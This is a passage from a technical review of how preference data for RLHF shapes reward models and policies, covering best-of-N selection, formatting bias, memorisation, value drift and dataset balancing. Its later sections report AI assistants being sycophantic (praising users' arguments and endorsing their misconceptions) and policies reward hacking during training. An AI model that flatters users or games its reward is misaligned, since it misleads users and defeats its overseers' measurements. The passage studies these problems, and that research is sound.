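Geng and colleagues also rebuilt the Tulu 3 preference data, using a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the preferred responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter one to write the rejected responses. A model tuned on this data matched Tulu 3 on 11 benchmarks, although the original recipe used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings. The preferred responses couldn't be much worse than what the starting model would write. Above that level, the size of the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses mattered most.

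### What picking the best of several responses does to the reward

Many developers generate $N$ responses to each prompt, pick the best and pair it with the worst of the rest or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what reward a model learns from such data.

The formula is simplest if the rejected response is a separate random draw from the same pool. Let $F(x,y)$ be the share of the pool that is no better than response $y$. The chance that all $N$ candidates are no better than $y$ is $F^N$, and the ideal reward is the logarithm of how much more often $y$ appears as the winner than in the pool. When each individual response is rare, this is approximately

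$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\log F(x,y) + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

The ranking is correct, but the size of a reward gap depends on $N$. Take a response at the 90th percentile of the pool and one at the median:

| Candidates per prompt | Reward gap | Implied preference for the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 16 | 8.82 | over 99.9% |

The quality of the responses is the same in every row. The reward gap between two responses also depends on how much of the pool lies between them, so two responses of nearly equal quality can get very different rewards if many others fall in between. In the usual method, where both responses come from the same set of candidates, the better one always wins. No finite scores fit those labels perfectly, but if the developer limits the size of the scores, the learned gaps approach the simpler case as $N$ grows.

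A drawback of a larger $N$ is that the dataset contains few comparisons between middling responses, because the winner is nearly always excellent. Pairing the best response with the worst makes this more pronounced, since almost every comparison is then between two extremes. Wide gaps are easier to learn from a few pairs, but a reward model also needs to order the responses in the middle.

In a synthetic test, generating more candidate responses per prompt (a larger $N$) improved accuracy when there were few pairs and reduced it when there were many. At 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to ten points higher with two candidates than with eight. With real prompts from UltraFeedback, more candidates also helped when there were few pairs, but made no difference when there were many. Accuracy was the same with 2,048 pairs and 16 candidates as with 8,192 pairs and two candidates, though the second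 option needed four times as many pairs and half as many generated responses.

Pukdee and colleagues also varied the quality of the responses in the pool. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it. They attribute this to mediocre but harmless responses filling the space between dangerous and acceptable ones, which widens the reward gap where it matters. For school mathematics, where the pool was already strong, adding more high-scoring responses made the reward model worse. For general instructions, accuracy improved when fewer responses were concentrated in the middle and upper range.

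The best responses to compare vary by task. A rule that every preferred response must score at least 8 might suit general chat, but it could remove useful safety pairs, such as one in which a clumsy refusal is preferred to dangerous instructions.

### Do the methods explain the disagreement?

These five studies measured different gaps, on data with different kinds of labels:

| Study | Source of the labels | How it measured the gap | What worked best |
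|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Language-model ratings | Difference on a scale from 0 to 9 | Moderate gaps between good responses |
| Lin and colleagues | One crowdworker's choice per pair | A reward model trained on the same dataset | The largest 40–60% of gaps |
| Qi and colleagues | Reddit votes and synthetic labels | Rewards implied by a tuned model | The smallest 10% of gaps |
| Geng and colleagues | The larger model's response wins | Difference in model size | Any useful gap above a minimum quality |
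| Pukdee and colleagues | A reward model that stands in for true preferences | Rank among the candidates | Wider gaps when pairs are scarce |

Label noise probably explains much of the disagreement about close pairs. A crowdworker who sees two similar responses may choose almost at random, and HH-RLHF records only one opinion per pair. A language model that rates responses consistently can still distinguish them, though its ratings may reflect its own biases. The Reddit labels in the study by Qi and colleagues also come from people, but each one combines many users' votes.

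The studies also measure the gaps between responses on different scales. For Llama-2, the 60% of pairs that Lin and colleagues kept had an average reward gap of 1.89, which corresponds to about 87% agreement between annotators. Some of those pairs might have been only two or three points apart on a ten-point scale, so the "large" gaps in one study could overlap with the "moderate" gaps in another.

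The two studies also disagree less about quality than they seem to. He and colleagues got poor results when the preferred response scored 6 or less, and many of those responses may have been worse than what the policy could already write. Geng and colleagues found that preference training needs to stay above roughly that level. The studies still disagree about whether good responses should be far apart, since one found that very wide gaps hurt and the other found that wider gaps helped.

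Noise and scale can't explain all the differences in the studies' results, because the studies also used different models, prompts and tests. A fair comparison, which none of the five made, would collect many human labels for each pair, then vary the gap between responses while holding quality, writers and task constant.

### How a surface feature becomes a preference

Two responses rarely differ only in quality. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and only 50 have a bulleted list in just one response. The other 9,950 pairs provide no direct evidence about lists, because both responses have one or neither does. If the response with the list is preferred in all 50, all the direct evidence favours lists, even if those responses were preferred because they were more accurate. How evenly a feature is split between preferred and rejected responses therefore matters more than how often it appears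 in the dataset.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues created this imbalance on purpose in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024). They started with UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than one point and deleted those with the formatting they wanted to study. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred response contained a list or bold text and the rejected one was the same response without that formatting. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on these mixtures and tested them on 200 other pairs for each format. A reward model indifferent to formatting would choose the formatted version half the time.

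| Added pairs as a share of the data | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The starting dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is no more than about 500 pairs. The effect is so large partly because nothing in the rest of the data counteracted it. A similar number of pairs might do less in a dataset where many rejected responses contain lists.

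The researchers then used the reward models to label responses for DPO. Every tuned policy used more lists and bold text than the original Llama model, even the one whose reward model was trained without added pairs. The increase was greater when training repeatedly generated and scored new responses, because formatting is easier to change than content. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, repeated DPO produced about as much formatting as a single round of ordinary DPO on 60,000 prompts.

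Preferences for formatting can also enter a dataset by accident. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with an emoji 86.75% of the time. A developer who uses it as a judge may teach a model these preferences even if the prompts are well balanced. Complete indifference to format isn't always desirable, though. Instructions for assembling a bed, for example, may be better as a numbered list.

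Deleting every pair that contains lists or bold text almost removed the bias toward that formatting, but it is a poor solution because it also removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench from 83.1% to 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues had better results with a reward model that predicts separate scores for quality and formatting. When they discarded the formatting score, the model chose responses with bold text 50.5% of the time, down from 89.0%, and responses with lists 53.0% of the time, down from 92.5%, while safety accuracy stayed at 82.9%.

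### What reward models memorise

A preference for lists is easy to test once someone suspects it. To look for shortcuts more broadly, Verhoeven and colleagues measured which pairs a reward model gets right only if it has trained on them. Their measure is *counterfactual memorization*:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{correct order}) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{correct order}) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

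If reward models trained on a pair give its correct order an average probability of 0.9, and models not trained on it give 0.4, the pair's score is 0.5. A score near zero can mean that the models learned a general rule that covers the pair, or that they failed on it whether or not they had trained on it, so the researchers also examined the two averages separately.

In experiments on PRISM and Community Alignment, each pair of responses was used to train 20 of the 25 reward models. The researchers labelled the responses for 84 features, such as politeness, complexity and refusal, and used a small neural network to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with the reward models' success on seen and unseen pairs.

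The reward models seemed to memorise easy pairs more than difficult ones, although one might hope for the reverse. When people had strongly preferred one response, the reward models did much better on pairs they had trained on, but hardly any better on unseen ones. Even after a reward model ranks an easy pair correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gap between the two rewards. For PRISM, the training loss included the strength of the preference, which might have contributed. But the effect also appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward models didn't have that information.

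This fits a less prominent result from Lin and colleagues, who found that keeping only pairs with large gaps made their reward models more confident but left accuracy on held-out pairs about the same. Their policies still improved, so held-out accuracy may not reflect all of the benefit of cleaner data.

The reward models' preference for certain language models in PRISM affected their judgments even on pairs they had trained on. When the same language model had written both responses, the reward models could not rely on that preference, and their performance fell.

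The reward models also relied on length and compliance as shortcuts. They did well on unseen pairs in which people chose the longer, more complex response, but mostly had to memorise pairs in which people chose the shorter one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had very brief preferred responses, sometimes a single word. The models also did well on unseen pairs when the preferred response complied with the request, but badly when it refused.

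This suggests checking the exceptions within each task, such as refusals and short answers, when balancing a dataset. A dataset can include them without teaching a reward model when they are appropriate. The model might memorise the examples and still prefer a long, compliant answer to a new prompt. The reward models had only one billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

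### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps every pair, even those with a possible shortcut, but gives less weight to pairs where the current reward model's judgment depends on style.

Before training, a set of rules creates versions of each preferred response with plainer formatting, fewer unnecessary words or a more neutral tone. Checks remove versions that stray too far from the original, and in mathematics and code the numbers have to stay the same. During training, the method compares the reward model's margin for the original pair with its margin when the plainer version replaces the preferred response. The pair's sensitivity score $s$ is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty if the change makes the rejected response win. Its weight in the loss is

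$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1-s)$$

If removing the headings reduces the margin from 2.0 to 1.6, the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If it reduces the margin to 0.9, the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1. The plainer versions are only for measuring sensitivity, and the reward model doesn't train on them as new preferences.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen reward models on HelpSteer3, with and without this method. Their main benchmark, RM-Bench, has a hard section where style is a poor guide to which answer is better.

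| Reward model | Training | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Bradley-Terry | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bradley-Terry | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% | 68.0% |

The method substantially raised scores on the hard section, but the smaller model started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and only rose to that level. The larger model improved less, and its overall score on RewardBench 2 hardly changed.

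When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's overall score on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, below its score with ordinary training. The reward model hadn't yet learned the shortcuts that the weights were meant to counter. Results improved steadily as the researchers updated the weights more often.

The method can detect only the kinds of style that its rules change, and it doesn't alter the rejected responses, which may contain shortcuts too. It could also shift the balance between tasks. If formatting helps make a recipe good or a set of instructions clear, the method will treat those pairs as sensitive to style and give them less weight, even though the annotators had good reason to prefer the formatted response.

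## How far do preferences in the data reach the values a finished model expresses?

A preference can be clear in the data and still have little effect on the finished model. Suppose annotators consistently prefer responses that point out the flaw in a user's business plan. After pretraining, the model may rarely criticise anyone, and SFT may add thousands of examples of warm encouragement. Even if the reward model learns to favour criticism, reinforcement learning can reward it only when the policy writes it, and only on the prompts the developer includes. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, the model will treat business plans differently only if what it learns from the problems generalises.

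### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model keeps some of the original's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of two groups of words from psychology. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love", concern relationships.

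Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than reward models built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. Even before any preference training, the pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

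To see how much preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference substantially, which is more than either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2 contains.

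Even 100,000 preference pairs didn't close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

These figures apply to small models and to one pair of values. The test also relies on one-word answers, which ordinary preference pairs rarely contain, so some of the inherited difference may persist because the data hardly relate to it. Christian and colleagues didn't try pairs that set agency directly against communion. The base model affects the policy in a second way, because the penalty in RLHF keeps the policy close to a starting point that was itself trained from a base model.

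### How SFT sets a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values models express during the later stages of training, SFT and preference training. They started with four base models (Llama 3 with three and eight billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with four and eight billion) and saved copies at regular intervals during both stages.

The researchers measured values through the stances a model takes. They used PRISM's prompts to build 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics. Each saved copy of the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. Two researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

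SFT changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. These shifts matched the examples related to the test questions, in which 72.3% of the WildChat responses were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca responses were supportive. Neither dataset's developers had set out to teach political stances.

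The researchers then continued training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with three algorithms. Two were PPO and DPO. The third, SimPO, resembles DPO but has no reference model, and pushes the preferred response ahead of the rejected one by a fixed margin in average log-probability per token. These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback, in percentage points:

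| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal or no drift and conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values. "Minimal" fits some of these results better than others. A 27-point rise is larger than Alpaca's effect on stances on immigration. DPO changed support only slightly, but it shifted responses from neutrality to opposition, which rose by 10 points on both immigration and climate change. There is good evidence that SFT has a large, early effect on stances, but weaker evidence that preference training on these datasets leaves them unchanged.

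### Is the training weak, or are the pairs uninformative?

The two responses in an ordinary pair usually take similar stances. Bhatia and colleagues estimated the stances in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and found that most preferred and rejected responses differed less in stance than in length, tone or style. A stance on immigration is therefore barely what Movva and colleagues call a measurable preference in these datasets.

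To test this explanation, the researchers built response pairs that deliberately differed in stance. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing response to each. In one version of the dataset they always labeled the supportive response as preferred, and in the other they always labeled the opposing response as preferred.

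When the smaller Llama model was trained on preference data favoring support for immigration, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 53 percentage points under DPO and 15 under SimPO, but did not rise under PPO. Data favoring opposition moved the DPO model only partway, and opposition didn't become its main stance. The paper reports a change of 0.46 for that run but labels it as support, so the size of the shift is unclear. Under PPO, reversing every preference label changed support by only two points.

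The DPO result shows that preference training can change a model's stances a great deal, so the response pairs in ordinary data must explain much of its weak effect there. But the synthetic dataset differs from UltraFeedback in its topics as well as in how much its paired responses disagree. All its prompts concern the tested topics, whereas UltraFeedback consists mostly of general instructions. Training on the same 9,453 prompts with their original responses would separate the effect of the disagreement from that of the topic mix.

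The algorithm also matters, since the same pairs led to very different stances. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. PPO may also be stable because it learns from responses the policy itself writes. If the policy almost never opposes immigration, PPO has few opposing responses to reward, while DPO trains directly on opposing text that another model wrote. Bhatia and colleagues' account of DPO is harder to follow, because they report that a larger $\beta$ let the policy move further. $\beta$ is the weight on staying close to the reference model, so one would expect the opposite.

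### A good reward model can train a policy badly

Most developers who use reinforcement learning choose a reward model partly by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well its benchmark predicts how a reward model performs in two uses.

For the first use, they generated 16 responses to each test prompt with one model, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its selections. For the second use, they tuned an eight-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tulu 3 project with PPO, using 17 different reward models. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and the project's DPO-tuned version averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so the extra accuracy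 made little difference. This agrees with the small policy gains that Ivison and colleagues found.

Some high-scoring reward models did much worse when used to train a policy. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, and also when the reward model had learned from one collection of prompts and PPO used another. The different starting model lowered results more, even though the reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3, which both descend from the same Llama base model. The drop persisted when Malik and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty.

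A plausible reason is that a reward model choosing among 16 finished responses scores text similar to what it was trained on, while PPO moves the policy towards text that a reward model with different training may score unreliably. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model rather than downloading the highest-scoring reward model. They compared only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy. Because they measured general performance, their results don't show which preferences were lost in the mismatched runs.

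### The prompts in reinforcement learning are a second mix

Developers also choose the prompts for reinforcement learning, which determine where the reward model's preferences can change the policy. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this choice at ByteDance with models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters.

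The researchers began with one million prompts and added five million more on mathematics, coding, creative writing and other tasks. The smaller model's overall test score was 37.7 with or without the added prompts. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's response above a reference answer. The reference was a known solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several SFT responses for the rest. The researchers read these highly rated responses and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer, a problem known as reward hacking.

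So they kept only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest reward scores, which they thought were harder and less open to reward hacking. Because scores were distributed differently across tasks, they first normalised them within each task. They also changed the training order, starting with code, then adding mathematics, then everything else. On the harder of two test sets, the larger model's score rose from 34.0 to 35.4. Prompt selection alone brought it to 35.1, and the new order mostly helped with code and science. Human raters' scores rose from 64.4 to 67.6. When the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, the smaller model got worse.

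The tasks also differed in how long training kept helping. Test scores rose throughout training on tasks where a program checked the answer. They rose until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model compared the response with a known solution. On tasks where it had only another model response for comparison, such as creative writing, scores started to fall after about 2,100 steps. A developer who keeps training for as long as code improves may therefore make the model worse at fiction or advice.

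Shen and colleagues measured skills rather than values. But Bai and colleagues had earlier reduced over-refusal partly by using more helpfulness prompts at this stage, which is evidence that the second mix affects conduct too.

### Sycophancy as a counter-case

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-studied case of comparison data affecting how a model behaves. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five commercial and open assistants they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it.

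To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, then used the results to predict which responses the crowdworkers chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

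The reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned partly from these data, sometimes rewarded agreement with false beliefs. It scored persuasive responses that endorsed a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsements still scored higher 45% of the time. The comparison with bare corrections is somewhat unfair, because the endorsements were the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no details.

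Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When it selected the best of several responses, two of the three kinds measured declined. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, sycophantic feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think pretraining and SFT probably contributed.

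Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when tuning makes this worse. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $q$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with it. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. For the exact RLHF solution, the probability of agreement changes by

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1-m_0)}{q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_0}$$

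Agreement increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, and the size of the increase also depends on the starting model. If $m_1$ is three times $m_0$, a model that agrees half the time will agree 75% of the time after training, but one that agrees 2% of the time will only reach 6%. SFT that teaches a model to correct mistakes can therefore limit the harm from a biased reward.

They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the average reward was higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger pool increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO-tuned model was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

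In at least one public failure of this kind, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy. According to Shapira and colleagues, the company attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. This is the developer's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment.

A newer audit suggests that the bias in the labels is smaller and less uniform than this history implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate warranted agreement from sycophancy by first judging whether the user's claim is valid. Their measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is more agreeable, minus the share in which it is less agreeable:

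| Pairs | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs with a claim by the user | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much stronger when the user is right about a fact than when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. On LMArena, the reverse is true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share its mistake. Community Alignment doesn't fit this conjecture well, since its annotators also started their own conversations but showed hardly any preference for agreement.

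Even if every label is correct, a reward model trained on a dataset where most users are right may learn that agreement is good in general, and so reward agreeing with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the labels to test it.

Researchers trained a small Llama model with rewards from a language-model judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one grading rubric emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with rubrics emphasising the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite rubrics. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. However, the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, and 20 random values gave mixed results. Context had a larger effect than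 the rubrics. Across 14 finished models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points on average.

When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in their comparison data, the tuned model almost stopped abandoning correct answers. This experiment is still the clearest evidence that such data can change this behavior.

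Preference data may change a model's sycophancy more readily than its political stances because the two responses in a pair can differ in sycophancy on any subject. In HH-RLHF, one response was more agreeable than the other in about 60% of the pairs that contained a claim by the user. Few pairs in a general dataset concern immigration, for example, and even in those, both responses usually take the same side.

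## How can a preference dataset be balanced in practice?

A model can learn only from the differences between the two responses in a preference pair, so balancing a preference dataset takes more than counting the prompts on each subject. A developer has to label the prompts, inspect the pairs, choose a target mix, sample or reweight the data to reach it, and test each part separately. Each step involves a judgment about what the model should learn, even when it looks like routine data processing.

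### Label the prompts by task and genre

Developers usually have a language model sort the prompts by task, as Djuhera and colleagues did with 12 categories. Their scheme put all creative writing in one category, so anyone who wants to know how much poetry a dataset contains has to divide that category further.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) labelled each preference pair by task. A language model also recorded how objective the preference was, how controversial the subject was, what qualities the user would want and how an annotator should judge that prompt. These labels can separate a bug fix, which either works or doesn't, from a question about which programming language to learn first, though both might count as coding.

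Small categories need checking by hand. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts ask for poems. A classifier that finds 90% of them and mislabels 1% of the other prompts as poetry will produce a "poetry" category with 900 real requests and 990 mistakes. If the developer then multiplies that category's weight by five, more than half of the extra weight goes to prompts that don't ask for poems.

The categories a developer chooses determine which gaps they can notice. A request for help telling your sister you won't be at her wedding could count as advice, editing or creative writing. If it counts as editing, the developer won't see that the dataset has very few prompts about difficult conversations.

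### Inspect what differs within the pairs

For each category, a developer can count how often the preferred response is longer, uses a list, refuses or agrees with the user, and how often each model wrote it. Totals for the whole dataset can be misleading. If the longer response is preferred in 70% of story pairs and 30% of an equal number of summary pairs, it is preferred in half of all these pairs, but length still predicts the label within each category.

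*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) proposes three measures for comparing preference datasets and tests them on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from LMArena. The tests used reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters.

*Effective sample size* concerns how much a reward model improves as it trains on more of the dataset. Doubling the training data from PKU-SafeRLHF raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset by 2.4% to 4.7% on average, the largest gain among the four datasets. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes made results worse. PKU-SafeRLHF did best on safety at every size, and 10,000 of its pairs beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that anyone releasing a dataset should report how much better a reward model does when trained on all of it than on 10% to 25% of it.

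*Noise invariance* measures how much accuracy a reward model keeps when some of the preferred and rejected responses are deliberately swapped. With 30% of the labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Every model retained accuracy well with UltraFeedback and LMArena, while the worst single result was with HH-RLHF.

Accuracy can stay stable even as label noise weakens the reward signal, because it depends only on which response scores higher. Suppose annotators prefer one response 90% of the time and the developer swaps a random 30% of the labels. The labels now favour that response $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 66\%$ of the time. It still wins, but the reward gap that fits the data shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66, so a policy trained on that reward gets a much weaker signal. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their reward models, whose predictions moved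 towards 50% as noise increased. Random swaps are also a poor guide to the effects of consistent errors, such as those of a judge that always favours bold text.

*Information content* is how dissimilar the two responses in a pair are, measured by comparing their embeddings. HH-RLHF has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Training on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more. Similarity is also a crude measure of how much a model can learn from a pair, because an informative pair can have almost identical embeddings. The two messages to a landlord that differ only in whether they set a deadline are an example.

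None of these measures shows whether a difference is a flaw. A developer who finds that refusals nearly always lose has to decide first whether the voters were wrong. The developer can then keep those pairs, delete them or swap their labels, as Movva and colleagues did with LMArena.

### Choose a target mix

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows how a simple selection rule can set a target. The team started with about 378,000 public preference pairs, 93% of them from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. They ranked each pair by the average score an existing reward model had given its responses, then kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else.

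As a result, mathematics made up 49.8% of the selected Magpie pairs and creative writing 1.3%, or 794 pairs. That mix suits the team's stated aim, which was mainly to improve mathematics and code. But the reward models are public, and other people use them for other tasks. Two models from this series scored close to chance on Ying and colleagues' English writing pairs. The shortage of creative writing may have contributed, but nobody has tested this by retraining the models with more of it.

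The team set the share of safety data by trial and error. Adding all the adversarial safety pairs, in which prompts disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look dangerous, reduced general accuracy more than it improved safety. They therefore kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the reward model ranked correctly. Safety improved with almost no loss of general accuracy, but the dataset lost the pairs that were hardest for the earlier model. This choice favors general accuracy over difficult safety cases, a tradeoff that a developer of a medical assistant might not want.

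Changing the mix also can't resolve a direct contradiction between two sources, which calls for separate reward models or a criterion in the input.

### Sample or reweight

Suppose a developer has 80,000 pairs of general chat, 15,000 of code and 5,000 of fiction. A flexible rule gives each source a share proportional to its size $n_k$ raised to a power $a$:

$$s_k = \frac{n_k^a}{\sum_j n_j^a}$$

With $a=1$, the shares match the sizes of the sources. With $a=0$, every source gets the same share. Values in between favour the smaller sources without making all of them equal. Here are the results for a training run that draws 60,000 pairs:

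| $a$ | Chat | Code | Fiction | Uses per chat pair | Uses per code pair | Uses per fiction pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.25 | 1.3 | 4 |

With equal thirds, the model trains on each fiction pair four times but on only a quarter of the chat pairs. The repetition makes the model more likely to overfit, memorising particular stories instead of learning what makes an ending work. Leaving out the other 60,000 chat pairs might also remove most of the dataset's questions about tax or bereavement.

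With $a=0.5$, fiction gets three times its original share, and the model trains on each fiction pair fewer than two times on average. This seems like a sensible compromise, but the formula doesn't determine the best value of $a$. A developer can try several values and check accuracy on fiction pairs held out of training. If that accuracy falls while accuracy on the training pairs keeps rising, the repetition is probably harmful.

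Reweighting the loss keeps all 100,000 pairs but doesn't avoid the problem. For equal thirds, each fiction pair needs 16 times the weight of a chat pair, so one mislabelled story does as much damage as 16 mislabelled chats. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted pairs that would estimate an average over the mix just as precisely, assuming that labels are equally noisy everywhere:

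$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2/n_k}$$

It gives 100,000 pairs for $a=1$, about 75,500 for $a=0.5$ and about 32,200 for $a=0$. Equal shares ($a=0$) therefore lose about two thirds of the data's statistical value for the mix as a whole, but they give fiction more weight.

The rule also weights each source only by its size, though size often reflects how cheap the pairs were to collect. Unless $a=1$, splitting a source in two raises its total share, just as splitting a task category does under equal shares.

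### Balance two properties at once

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, balanced their data without repeating any pairs. They built ToolRM, a family of reward models that judge whether an assistant has correctly used outside software, such as a flight-booking service. A program scored each response from 0 to 1 by checking its software requests against a reference answer. A pair's *preference intensity* is the difference between its two responses' scores.

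Their raw material was lopsided, with one of seven source datasets supplying half of the examples and another supplying 1.5%. They selected 30,000 pairs in four steps:

1. They grouped the pairs by source and by preference intensity, using ten equal bands, which makes up to 70 groups.
2. Within each group, they put the most complex tasks first, counting the software requests and their details in the reference answer.
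3. Starting with the smallest group, they took every pair in any group that was no larger than an equal share of the remaining places.
4. They divided the places left over evenly among the larger groups and took the most complex pairs from each.

To build a dataset of 60,000 pairs from the three sources above, this procedure takes all 5,000 fiction pairs, all 15,000 code pairs and 40,000 chat pairs. Fiction makes up 8% of the mix, the largest share possible without repeating pairs.

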